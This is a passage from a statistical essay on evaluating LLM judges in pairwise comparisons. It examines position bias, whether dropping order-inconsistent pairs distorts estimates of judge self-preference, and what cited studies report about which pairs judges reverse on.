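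Using several judges does not always solve the problem. Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families, each supplying one response and one judge. If both judges are split evenly between the responses, the responses may be equally good and the judges unbiased. Or the first response may be better, with the first judge biased against its own family and the second biased in favour of its own. A judge from a third family can tell the two cases apart, because neither response comes from its own family.

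### When filtering gives the right answer

A good statistical argument supports using only consistent pairs. Suppose θ is the same for every pair but δ can vary. If an analyst only wants to estimate θ, the δ values are what statisticians call nuisance parameters. One way to eliminate them is to count how often the judge picked the first slot in each pair, and use only the information that remains once this count is known.

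If the judge picked the first slot twice or not at all, the count already determines both verdicts, so the pair has nothing more to add about θ. These are the inconsistent pairs. If the judge picked the first slot once, it chose the same response in both orders, and the count does not show which one. The probability that it was the target is

e^(2θ) / (1 + e^(2θ))

This expression contains no δ. The method, known as conditional likelihood, therefore uses only consistent pairs. Xu and colleagues call this kind of conditioning the standard remedy for nuisance parameters, citing Andersen (1970) and Chamberlain (1980).

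To recover θ, the analyst takes the log-odds of the filtered win rate and halves them. A filtered rate of 0.690 has log-odds of 0.8, and half of that is 0.4, the θ that produced it. The corresponding order-free win rate is 0.599. The full-data rate of 0.578 has log-odds of only 0.32. If all pairs share one θ, filtering and then halving estimates θ better than half credit does. Without the halving, the filtered rate exaggerates the preference.

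Liu and colleagues use the same argument in reverse. They wanted to estimate the slot pull, so the judge's preference between the responses was the nuisance. Groups of verdicts in which a judge always chose the same response help measure preference but not position bias, so the analysis excluded them and kept 2,635 of 4,201 groups.

### What goes wrong when pairs differ

The argument fails when θ varies between pairs. Suppose half the pairs have θ = 2 and half have θ = −1, so the average is 0.5. With δ = 1, half the filtered log-odds is 0.26, about half the true average.

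Two errors push the estimate in opposite directions. The filter keeps 71% of the pairs with θ = 2 but only 50% of those with θ = −1, so pairs that favour the target are overrepresented, which raises the estimate. But the judge already chooses the target on 98% of the consistent pairs with θ = 2. Because that rate cannot go much higher, the pooled result barely reflects the strength of the preference, which lowers the estimate. If the filter kept equal numbers of pairs from each group, the estimate would be only 0.10. The uneven filtering raises it to 0.26, which is closer to the truth only because the two errors partly cancel.

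Position bias now affects the filtered estimate as well.

| Slot pull δ | Pairs kept | Full-data win rate | Filtered win rate | Half the filtered log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.575 | 0.607 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.576 | 0.625 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.565 | 0.665 | 0.34 |

Each row describes a judge with the same preferences. The filtered win rate rises with the slot pull because a stronger pull causes the filter to remove more pairs with weaker preferences, which in this example are against the target. If the weaker preferences were for the target, the filtered rate would fall instead. The filter cancels position bias within each pair, but position bias still affects the result by determining which pairs remain.

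The full-data win rate changes much less and stays within about 0.01 of the correct order-free value, 0.575. This is partly luck, because half credit understates the preference for the target in one group and the preference against it in the other, and the two errors nearly cancel. The errors would not nearly cancel in a set where most preferences are in the same direction.

Variation in δ is less of a problem than variation in θ. If θ is the same for all pairs, the filtered odds are e^(2θ) for every pair, whatever its slot pull, and therefore for the whole set. Cai and colleagues simulated judges whose slot pull varied between pairs and analysed the verdicts as though the pull were constant. As the standard deviation of the pull rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between one of their estimates and the true ranking fell only from 0.978 to 0.932.

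A team can check whether a shared θ is plausible from its own counts. A judge with the same mild preference on every pair must reverse often, so it cannot produce many consistent wins for both responses. In the model, a shared θ implies that

√T + √O ≤ 1

The earlier example with 40 consistent wins, 20 consistent losses and 40 reversals breaks this limit, since the sum is 1.08. Wang and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also breaks it, with a sum of about 1.11. In both cases, either the judge's preference varied between pairs or its two verdicts were not independent. Staying within the limit does not prove that θ is the same for every pair, because a strong pull toward one slot can hide a lot of variation.

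### What goes wrong when verdicts are not independent

Halving the filtered log-odds is correct only if the two verdicts are independent. Suppose two judges would each choose the target 60% of the time if order had no influence. Both follow the first slot half the time, but in different ways.

The first judge always gives the same verdict on an identical prompt. On half the pairs it chooses by slot, so all of those pairs are inconsistent. On the other half it chooses the same answer in either order, so all of those are consistent, and it chooses the target in 60% of them. The filtered win rate is therefore 0.60, which is exactly right. Halving the log-odds would lower it to 0.55.

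The second judge decides afresh each time. Half the time it picks whichever option comes first, and otherwise it picks the target 60% of the time. It picks the target 80% of the time when the target comes first and 30% when it comes second. Its filtered win rate is 63%, which is above its true preference of 60%, and halving the log-odds gives 57%, which is below it. Halving fails even though the verdicts are independent, because the effect of position does not add to this judge's preference in log-odds.

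Both judges have a full-data win rate of 0.55, so this rate does not distinguish them. Repeating an identical prompt would, because the first judge would never change its verdict, while the second would change it 32% of the time when the target comes first and 42% of the time when the target comes second.

Current judges seem to have firm views on most pairs, and those views seem to differ widely from pair to pair. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1, a setting that allows random variation, and the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were similarly stable. A judge with θ = 0.4 and δ = 1 on every pair would change its verdict on a repeated prompt 32% to 46% of the time. The low observed rates therefore make a shared θ unrealistic and suggest that two verdicts on the same pair are not independent evidence. In simulations by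 Cai and colleagues where both orders shared the same random disturbance, confidence intervals that assumed independence were too narrow, and they became less reliable as the number of verdicts grew.

Even for a judge with firm verdicts, the filtered estimate is right only if the pairs on which the slot overrides the judge's preference are representative of all pairs. For the first judge, 0.60 is correct because the target would also have won 60% of the discarded pairs. If the judge would otherwise have split those pairs evenly, the correct win rate would be 0.55, which is the half-credit result.

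## When dropping pairs is harmless: missing-data assumptions and causal graphs

Dropping inconsistent pairs creates a missing-data problem, and statisticians have worked out when such problems bias a result. The missing value here is the judge's order-free preference, the choice it would make if the order had no influence. Missing data are normally values that nobody recorded, such as the weight of a patient who skipped an appointment, but for an inconsistent pair the analyst has both verdicts. An analyst who filters assumes that a consistent pair reveals the order-free preference and that an inconsistent pair does not.

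### Three kinds of missing data

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out conditions under which an analyst can ignore why data are missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases. To apply them to judging, suppose a judge has a firm preference on every pair but sometimes follows the slot instead. When it follows the slot, its judgments of that pair are inconsistent, so the filter drops the pair.

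Data are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of being missing. This would be true of a judge that follows the slot on a randomly chosen half of its pairs. The filter then discards half the data but doesn't distort the estimate. If the judge prefers the target on 60% of all pairs, it also does so on about 60% of the pairs that remain. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. People label a randomly drawn subset of the items that an LLM judge has assessed, so the human labels for the other items are missing completely at random.

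Data are missing at random if the chance of being missing depends only on recorded information. Suppose the judge sees 100 coding pairs and 100 maths pairs, and prefers the target on 70% of the coding pairs and 50% of the maths pairs, so the correct overall figure is 60%. If the judge chooses by slot on a random half of the coding pairs and a random tenth of the maths pairs, the filter keeps 50 coding pairs and 90 maths pairs, and the filtered estimate is 57%. The analyst knows the subject of each pair, so she can calculate the two rates separately and average them to get 60%.

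In the remaining case, data are missing not at random, meaning that the chance of being missing still depends on something unknown after accounting for everything on record. This would happen if a judge followed the slot whenever its preference was weak and nothing on record showed how weak each preference was. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of a textbook on missing data, gives a close parallel from opinion research, where people with weaker opinions may respond less often.

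Real judges do not fit the first case. Brocai and Becker found far more reversals on pairs that people rated as close, so the dropped pairs are not a random sample. Choosing between the other two cases is harder, because it depends on how well human ratings capture what makes a pair close for the judge. We cannot tell this from the verdicts, which do not show what the judge would have preferred on the dropped pairs.

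For likelihood-based methods, Rubin's conditions also require that the parameter determining which data go missing be distinct from the one the analyst wants to estimate. Self-preference fails this requirement because it affects both which response wins and whether the verdicts agree. If the data are otherwise missing at random, this overlap does not bias the estimate, but it does mean that the filter discards useful information, since the pattern of reversals is evidence about self-preference.

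### What an inconsistent pair can mean

All of this presupposes that the judge has a preference on the dropped pairs. There are three ways to read an inconsistent pair:

- **Indifference:** the judge has no preference, and the slot breaks the tie.
- **Noise:** the judge has a preference but applies it with random error, and one of the two verdicts went the other way by chance.
- **Override:** the judge has a preference, but the pull of the slot is stronger.

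*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences that language models express between outcomes, proposes that when a prompt forces a choice, models such as GPT-4o pick "A" in both orders to convey that they have no preference. The evidence comes from comparing statistical models of these preferences that do and do not combine the two orders. It is indirect, because averaging the orders would also make sense if an option's position were overriding weak preferences.

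A cleaner test is to offer two identical options, which leaves nothing to prefer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) did this with investment portfolios. Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000 on an index of how evenly they treated identical portfolios, where 1 is perfectly even. Yet both scored perfectly at choosing the better portfolio when one was clearly superior. So a model with no reason to prefer either option may well choose by position or label, but choosing by position doesn't show that a model had no preference.

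Indifference cannot explain every reversal. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured models' certainty on questions with 20 possible answers by asking about each answer alone, so order could not affect the measurement. The models then answered each question twice, with the options in different orders. Their answers changed on more than a third of questions when the leading option had a probability below 0.8, and still changed on 7% when that probability was at least 0.999, where a model can hardly be indifferent. These rates may not carry over to pairs, because 20 options allow many more errors than two.

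*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) formalizes the noise reading by treating each verdict as a random draw, and it defines consistency by repeating the same comparison in the same order. Such repetition also tests for noise, because a noisy judge should change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested rarely did so, so noise probably cannot explain why a judge reverses its verdict on half its pairs.

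Won, Jang and Kim (2026) provide evidence for override in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each a choice between two values, and collected 40 answers per dilemma, swapping the labels for half of them. They called a dilemma "position-locked" if the model mostly gave the same letter in both arrangements. A model that answered at random would be locked on about 34% of dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% when it answered through a subscription client, 39% through the developer interface and 22% with reasoning enabled.

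DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed even more. It was locked on every dilemma when run through a client that left it little room to reason, but on only 22% with reasoning enabled. A 0-to-1 index of how firmly it favoured one side rose from 0.06 to 0.63. An indifferent model should not start choosing firmly just because it can reason more. But reasoning may also create a preference, and Won and colleagues do not treat the answers given with reasoning as the model's true values.

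Half credit is accurate for pairs where the judge is indifferent, but it misses any preference that the slot overrides. Most judges probably produce all three kinds of reversal.

### When there is no hidden winner

If a judge is indifferent between two responses, the question of which one it prefers has no right answer. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients die during a trial. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discusses a drug trial that measures quality of life after two years. He argues that the outcomes of patients who died "are not missing; they are undefined."

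Leaving out the patients who died can reverse the result. In Rubin's invented example, the drug raises quality of life from 700 to 900 among patients who would survive with or without it. It also saves other patients, whose quality of life is only 600. Survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug looks harmful.

*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002) provides the remedy. Frangakis and Rubin group patients by whether they would survive with or without the drug, only with it, only without it, or not at all. Treatment cannot move a patient from one group to another, so comparisons within a group are fair. The drug has a well-defined effect on quality of life only among patients who would survive either way.

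For an LLM judge, judging consistently corresponds to survival, and having written the target response corresponds to treatment. Suppose the target's author and an outside judge each assess the same 100 pairs, and all their reversals come from indifference.

| Number of pairs | Outside judge | Author of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Target twice | Target twice |
| 10 | Inconsistent | Target twice |
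| 30 | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| 10 | Other response twice | Inconsistent |
| 20 | Other response twice | Other response twice |

The author's results match the earlier example of 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 reversals. The outside judge has 30 wins, 30 losses and 40 reversals. Each judge keeps 60% of the pairs, but they have only 50 of those pairs in common.

The estimate of self-preference depends on which pairs the analyst uses. If inconsistent pairs get half credit, the target wins 60% of the time when its author is the judge and 50% with the outside judge, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the analyst drops each judge's inconsistent pairs, the win rates are 67% and 50%, a difference of 17 points. On the 50 pairs that both judges decide consistently, the target wins 60% with each judge, so there is no difference.

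Using only the pairs that both judges decide consistently compares them on the same pairs, but it hides the self-preference in this example. The bias turns ties into wins and losses into ties, but never a loss directly into a win, so it doesn't change any verdicts on the shared pairs. A small bias may often work this way.

If the judge really is indifferent on inconsistent pairs, the fullest description is the shares of wins, losses and ties. Here, authorship adds 10 wins and removes 10 losses. Half credit reduces the three shares to one number by scoring a tie halfway between a win and a loss. Rubin refuses to assign a similar value to death because people would disagree about what it should be. A tie has a more natural value, so half credit seems reasonable here.

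Two judges can assess the same pair, so a table like the one above can be built from real data. This isn't possible in a drug trial, where each patient receives either the drug or the alternative, so nobody can observe which group the patient belongs to. However, the outside judge may differ from the author in ways other than authorship, such as how much it favors long answers, and the table would reflect those differences too.

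### How the filter links authorship to quality

If the judge does have a preference on inconsistent pairs, the analyst needs to know whether those pairs differ from the rest. A causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, can help. Here, arrows run from authorship and the quality gap to the judge's preference, from the preference and the slot pull to each of the two verdicts, and from the verdicts to consistency.

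Authorship, quality and slot pull therefore all affect consistency, which makes it a collider. Analysing only one value of a collider can create a false association between its causes. *Covariates*, part of an online textbook, retells an example from Elwert and Winship (2014) about Hollywood actors. Suppose talent and beauty are unrelated in the population, but either can make someone a successful actor. A successful actor who lacks one trait must then have the other, so the two traits are associated when the analysis includes only successful actors.

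Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004) argue in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that many apparently different selection biases share this structure, in which the analysis is restricted by a common effect of two variables. One variable is the exposure or a cause of it, and the other is the outcome or a cause of it. The filter fits this description, with authorship as the exposure, the verdict as the outcome, and quality as a cause of the verdict.

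The logistic judge from the earlier mathematical model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the judge's own response is better by 1 on half the pairs and worse by 1 on the other half, and the slot pull is 1.

| | Own response better by 1 | Own response worse by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rate with no self-preference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Retention rate with self-preference of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
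| Own response's win rate among kept pairs, with self-preference of 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

When a judge prefers its own responses, the filter keeps a larger share of the pairs in which self-preference and quality favor the same response than of those in which they partly cancel. As a result, the judge's own response is better in 50% of all pairs but in 59% of the pairs the filter keeps.

Without self-preference, the judge's own response would win half the time, with or without the filter. With self-preference, the order-free win rate is 0.598, the full-data estimate is 0.588 and the filtered estimate is 0.671. The filter makes a preference of about 10 points look like 17. Most of the error comes from the changed mix of pairs, since the filtered estimate would have been 0.611 if the filter had kept equal numbers from the two halves.

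These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent, which is doubtful for current judges. Suppose instead that the judge has a fixed preference on each pair and never changes its verdict on a repeated prompt, but its chance of choosing its own response in each order is unchanged. The distortion is then smaller but remains. The judge's own response is better in 55% of the kept pairs, and the filtered estimate is 0.640.

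Laugesen, Dekkers and colleagues (2025) point out in *When selection becomes selection bias* that selecting cases does not always cause bias, and that this kind of bias is often self-inflicted. It is self-inflicted here, because the analyst already has the verdicts she discards. In this example, the filter does no harm if the judge has no self-preference, because it then removes pairs equally from both halves.

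The filter can mislead even when no bias exists. In the earlier example with preferences of 2 and −1, judges with identical preferences had higher filtered win rates if their slot pull was stronger. If the judge with the stronger pull were the target's author, this difference would look like self-preference.

### Why randomising the order does not solve the problem

Randomising the order, or running both orders, ensures that neither response benefits from its slot on average. This protects an estimate that uses every verdict, apart from the pull towards one half that the earlier model predicts. It does not by itself prevent selection bias when inconsistent pairs are dropped.

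A balanced design does not protect a filtered estimate from bias, because the filter acts after the judge has seen the responses. In the example above, the judge assesses every pair in both orders, yet its own response is still better in 59% of the kept pairs. Hernán and colleagues make the same point about randomised trials, where bias can still arise if treatment affects who drops out.

They also note that a trial avoids one form of selection bias if people agree to take part before the researchers assign treatments, since the treatment then cannot influence who volunteers. Similarly, an evaluation team can select pairs by human ratings before the judge sees them, for instance by leaving out pairs that people consider equally good. The judge's self-preference then cannot influence which pairs the team keeps.

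According to *Invited Commentary* (2017), selecting on something that affects the outcome but is unrelated to the exposure can also cause selection bias if the exposure has a real effect. For the logistic judge, a self-preference of 0.5 raises the order-free win rate by 12 points when the responses are equally good. If the judge's own response is better or worse equally often, the increase is 10 points when the gap is 1 and only 2 points when the gap is 3. A team that removes close pairs in advance may therefore measure self-preference correctly on the remaining pairs but underestimate it for the full set.

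### When adjusting for quality helps

Another possible remedy is to record each response's quality and adjust for it. In the worked example, a team could calculate the filtered win rate separately for pairs where the judge's own response is better and pairs where it is worse, then average the two. This lowers the estimate from 0.671 to 0.611, much closer to the order-free rate of 0.598.

The average is this close partly by luck, because the adjustment corrects the mix of pairs but not the verdicts within each half. Where the judge's own response is better, the order-free win rate is 0.82 and the filtered rate is 0.95. Where it is worse, the rates are 0.38 and 0.27. These errors nearly cancel in the average. A team measuring how often the judge wrongly prefers its own response would look only at the pairs where that response is worse, and the adjustment would leave the filtered rate for those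 pairs at 0.27.

Comparing the judge with human raters on the kept pairs does not undo the filter, because the filter has already removed many of the pairs on which self-preference mattered. In the example, the judge chooses its own response in 67% of the kept pairs, and people would call that response better in 59%, an excess of 8 points. This is close to the 9-point excess with every pair and half credit. But if the quality gap is 2 instead of 1, the excess is 6 points with every pair and less than 2 points with the kept pairs.

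Adjustment also requires a measure of quality from outside the judge because, as Xu and colleagues showed, an analyst cannot separate quality from bias using verdicts alone. The judge's own scores are no better, because self-preference may raise them. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the scores of its own responses. If the analyst compares only pairs with the same difference in score, the judge will treat its own responses and others alike, and the self-preference will disappear from the results.

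Hernán and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. Comparing cases with the same value of a recorded variable works only if the exposure does not affect that variable and shares no cause with it. Blind human ratings of fixed responses should meet this condition when the analyst changes only the judge, but may not when she compares responses by different authors, since the author affects response quality.

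Weighting can handle some of these situations. If a judge is consistent on a quarter of the pairs of a certain kind, each consistent pair of that kind counts as four. Hernán and colleagues explain that this can work even when the exposure affects the recorded variable, because the final estimate still covers all cases together. Weighting requires the analyst to have recorded everything that affects both selection and the outcome, which no test can confirm.

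Consistency also poses a particular difficulty because the analyst calculates it from the verdicts. Breen and Ermisch, in *Using inverse probability weighting to address post-outcome collider bias*, study colliders that come after the outcome and find that weighting removes the bias in some situations and only reduces it in others. For the logistic judge, weighting by quality and authorship gives 0.611, the same as averaging the two halves. If hidden features of the pairs also affect consistency, the analyst must model the selection explicitly, for example with Heckman's method. If a judge reverses on every pair of a certain kind, there are no consistent pairs of that kind left to weight.

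## Which pairs receive inconsistent verdicts

Weighting and adjustment work only if the analyst knows what makes a judge reverse its verdict. Several studies of what predicts reversal confirm that inconsistent pairs are not a random sample, but their findings differ on how much the difficulty of a pair matters.

### Pairs on which the judge is unsure

The clearest evidence comes from individual pairs judged by JEV, a model that gives a probability for each possible answer. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports how often JEV's choice changed when the two statements in each of 27,367 pairs were swapped, grouped by the probability JEV gave to the option it chose.

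| Probability of chosen option | Pairs | Reversed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.55% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11.46% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.39% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0.00% |

JEV's verdicts reversed on about 9% of all pairs, and 84% of those reversals came from the top row, which holds a fifth of the pairs. Filtering out the inconsistent verdicts would therefore remove mostly weak preferences.

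The table doesn't show why JEV's probability was near one half. The two statements may have been equally good, or a bias may have offset a real difference between them. Either would produce such a probability, because it comes from the same judge as the verdict.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) provides further evidence that reversals are predictable. For four judges, the researchers recorded the model's internal activations while it compared a pair in one order, then used a linear classifier to predict from them whether the verdict would change after a swap. The classifier worked on pairs held out of its training and did better than predictors that ignored the activations. The activations therefore contain information about which pairs will reverse, but the study doesn't show whether that information concerns quality, length or authorship.

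### Pairs of similar quality

Shi and colleagues studied the difference in quality between responses. They collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on responses by about 40 models to 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-development benchmark. The judges compared each response with a fixed baseline, which was Vicuna-13B's answer on MT-Bench and a human's on DevBench.

When judges saw some identical prompts three times, a test of whether they were erratic, the most frequent choice accounted for over 85% of the answers for most judges and 97% for GPT-4. Swapping the order of the responses had a much larger effect. GPT-4 was consistent on 82% of MT-Bench pairs, while Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of them and on only 23% of DevBench pairs.

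Shi and colleagues then measured how far each model was from its opponent in quality:

quality gap = |overall win rate − 1/2|

The overall win rate gives half credit for inconsistent pairs. On MT-Bench, all the judges were more consistent when the quality gap was larger, and a regression that predicted consistency confirmed the link. Removing the quality gap from the regression increased the unexplained variation by 25%, about as much as removing the judge's identity. On DevBench, removing the quality gap increased it by 24%, but the judge's identity mattered far more.

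Part of this link is arithmetic, because the gap is calculated from the judges' verdicts. When a judge reverses its verdict, each model gets half credit, which pulls its win rate towards one half. Suppose two models each win 80% of their consistent pairs, but the judge is consistent on 90% of the first model's pairs and 50% of the second's. Their overall win rates are 77% and 65%, giving quality gaps of 0.27 and 0.15. The second model looks closer to its opponent only because the judge reversed more often. A large gap also guarantees high consistency. For example, a model with an overall win rate of 90% must have consistent verdicts on at least 80% of its pairs.

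However, Brocai and Becker measured closeness with human ratings, which do not depend on the judge, and still found many more reversals on close pairs. The link is therefore not only arithmetic, and the regression by Shi and colleagues probably overstates a real effect. The regression also cannot identify the pairs responsible, because the gap describes a model's results over a set of questions, and a model that usually beats its opponent may still give some answers that are no better.

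In the same regression, consistency was almost unrelated to the average length of the responses. Removing average length increased the unexplained variation by less than 1% on either benchmark. But this is weak evidence about length bias, which depends on the difference in length between two responses. That difference can be the same for two long answers as for two short ones.

### Pairs that people find hard

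In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in machine translation. Three people compared each pair of Chinese translations, and the researchers called a pair easy if all three agreed and hard if only two did. Seven LLM judges compared each pair in both orders. The table shows the judges' average consistency.

| Source language | Criterion | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
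| English | Faithfulness | 64.4% | 68.5% |
| English | Fluency | 70.1% | 59.3% |
| English | Style | 66.5% | 61.3% |
| Russian | Faithfulness | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Russian | Fluency | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| Russian | Style | 65.9% | 66.5% |

Consistency fell clearly in only one row, English fluency, where it was lower on hard pairs for all seven judges. Across the six rows, the average fell by just over one point. But hard pairs lowered the judges' agreement with the human majority, for example from 57.6% to 43.4% on English faithfulness. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficulty and sensitivity to order are partly separate problems.

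The small number of hard pairs makes this conclusion less secure. The published percentages are consistent with groups of only 32 to 59 hard pairs, which gives each judge's consistency a standard error of roughly 6 to 8 points. All seven judges saw the same pairs, so averaging over them reduces this error less than it would if they had seen different ones.

Different definitions of difficulty probably explain some of the conflict with the other studies. People may disagree about a pair because the two translations are almost equally good, or because they differ on which fault is worse, such as an omitted detail or a wrong name. In the second case, a judge could have a firm view and choose the same translation in both orders. Brocai and Becker instead measured how far apart people rated the two texts, which is closer to what determines whether a slot can change the verdict.

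Allowing ties may also affect consistency, because a judge that sees no difference can call a tie in both orders, which counts as consistent. Ties made up 32% of the judges' verdicts on English faithfulness, where consistency was higher on hard pairs. They made up only 6% on fluency and 2% on style, where consistency was lower on hard pairs. This explanation fits individual judges less well. QwQ-32B called a tie in only 14% of its faithfulness verdicts, yet its consistency rose the most on hard pairs, from 60% to 78%.

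Difficulty also depends on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the reversal rates of 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder benchmark that labels responses by whether they are correct. The average rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. Opus agreed with 96% of the JudgeBench labels and GPT-4o-mini with 68%. When only one response is correct, a judge that can't solve the problem may be close to guessing, even if the pair is easy for a judge that can.

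The filter can therefore remove different pairs from the same benchmark depending on the judge. If one judge performs poorly on mathematics, the filter may remove many of the mathematics pairs from its results while leaving another judge's results nearly complete.

### Repeatable verdicts can still depend on order

Norman and colleagues also show why an analyst should measure repeatability separately from order consistency. Their full study covered 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. For the 17 judges mentioned above, they ran each pair three to five times and also swapped the order. Three of those judges show the possible combinations of repeatability and position bias on MT-Bench. The repeatability score measures agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1. A position-bias score of 0 means the judge has no net preference for either slot.

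| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | Reversed after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the group and had the strongest position bias of all 21. Its verdicts almost never changed on an identical prompt, so nearly all its reversals must come from the order of the responses. MiniMax was the least repeatable. Its results imply that roughly one verdict in ten would change if the same prompt were repeated, so chance may account for about half its reversals.

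A filter would drop almost the same share of pairs from MiniMax and Qwen, but the two judges' verdicts are inconsistent for different reasons. Running each prompt several times and taking the majority verdict could recover some of MiniMax's pairs but would recover almost none of Qwen's.

Even reversals caused by chance are more common on some pairs than others. *The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated comparisons on 29 questions with two judges. Each judge changed its verdict more than 20% of the time on eight questions, mostly in coding, writing and reasoning. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict 56% of the time. Filtering out inconsistent verdicts therefore removes some types of question more often than others, so the remaining pairs are not a random sample.

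### Weaker judges lose more pairs

More capable judges usually reverse their verdicts less often. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The smallest Qwen reversed on 32.0% of pairs and the MiniMax models on 11.7% to 14.7%. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and reversal rate was −0.957.

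That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from eight judges in two families and the two measures are not fully independent. When one of two responses is correct, a judge that reverses its verdict when the order changes must be wrong in one of the orders. If it reverses on 32% of pairs, its accuracy averaged over both orders cannot exceed 84%. Yang, Hou and Yang make no claim about what causes the correlation.

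Filtering out inconsistent verdicts divides the measured preference by the retention rate, which makes it 47% larger for the smallest Qwen and 13% to 17% larger for the MiniMax models.

Capable judges can still be inconsistent on some tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same slot in both orders on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 78.7% in another. Both rates, like the one in the panel of Awuni and colleagues, exceed the 50% maximum that independent noise around a stable preference could produce. Filtering may therefore remove most of a judge's pairs on long answers, even if the judge does well on short ones.

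### Languages, criteria and ties

Filtering can also change the mix of languages and criteria. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 judges compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on five criteria. On average, verdicts stayed the same 64.8% of the time when the two responses were swapped, ranging from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

On a scale from −1 to 1, bias toward the first slot averaged 0.20 for relevance and 0.06 for naturalness. It was about 0.20 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, but below 0.10 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. The language subsets differ in size, tasks and the models that wrote the responses, so language itself may not be the cause of these differences.

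Self-preference also varied by criterion. Judges favored responses from their own model or family by 5.7 percentage points more than the comparison group on overall quality, but by only 1.7 points on safety. If a filter removes more pairs for one criterion than for others, the pooled estimate will give that criterion less weight. Analysts can easily correct this by calculating separate results for each language and criterion, since they know both for every pair.

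Verdicts can change often even when the slot pull is small. Qwen3-32B had a score of −0.01 but kept its verdict only 68.1% of the time. Some of its reversals favored the first slot and some the second, and many other changes involved a tie.

How a filter treats ties can determine how many pairs it removes. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 13.2% of comparisons when the order was reversed, but it chose the same slot both times on only 3.3%. In the remaining changed verdicts, it named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. A filter that drops every changed verdict would remove four times as many of Gemini's comparisons as one that drops only conflicting winners. For GPT-4o-mini, the two filters would remove 33.0% and 28.8%, so the choice between them would matter much less.

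### Do judges with a preference reverse less?

If a judge strongly favors something about a response, the slot the response appears in should have less influence on the verdict. The results for different criteria in *PRIMEAPE* hint at this. The slot's influence was weakest for naturalness, where judges chose the longer response 6.5 points more often than people did, and strongest for relevance, where the difference was only 1.4 points. But there were only five criteria, and a preference for longer responses may partly reflect their content.

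*mimeo* contains a similar hint. Four judges compared 112 pairs of answers and said which sounded more like a named expert. Two of them tended to prefer answers based on a model's general impression of the expert over answers based on the expert's published work, and these two were also the most consistent on that question. In one set of tasks, they kept their verdict on 72% and 58% of pairs, compared with 54% and 42% for the other two judges. In a second set, the figures were 93% and 88%, compared with 79% and 71%.

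This pattern would be expected if judges reverse their verdicts less often on pairs where they have a strong preference. It could also arise because frequent reversals move a judge's result towards one half, which makes a preference harder to detect. Or it could be chance, since any given two of the four judges would be the most consistent in one out of six random orderings. The pattern also disappeared when the same judges compared the quality of the answers, and the study presents it as exploratory.

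### The comparison that is missing

The most direct test would compare reversal rates on pairs that include the judge's own answer with rates on similar pairs that do not. No published study appears to report this comparison, or reversal rates by the difference in length between the two responses. The main results of *PRIMEAPE* cover consistency, length preference and self-preference, but do not show how consistency varies with the other two.

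In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus compare their own answers with answers by Llama 3.1 70B. All three reversed their verdicts on more than 45% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. The study had no matching set of pairs without the judge's own answers, so these rates may reflect strong position bias rather than an effect of judging their own work.

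Claude's results show how much the estimate could depend on the pairs that filtering removes. Claude chose its own answer in both orders on 51.8% of pairs and Llama's in both orders on 1.8%. Dropping the other 46.4% gives Claude a win rate of 96.6%, which suggests self-preference because it is above the 88.0% from the reference judgment. Counting each of those pairs as half a win instead gives 75.0%, which is below the reference and doesn't suggest self-preference. Whether Claude shows self-preference depends on which answers it would prefer in those pairs if order had no effect. Correlating reversals with some other feature of the pairs cannot reveal that.

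Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 judges on pairs with and without the judge's own answer, but their measure cannot distinguish reversals from consistent losses.

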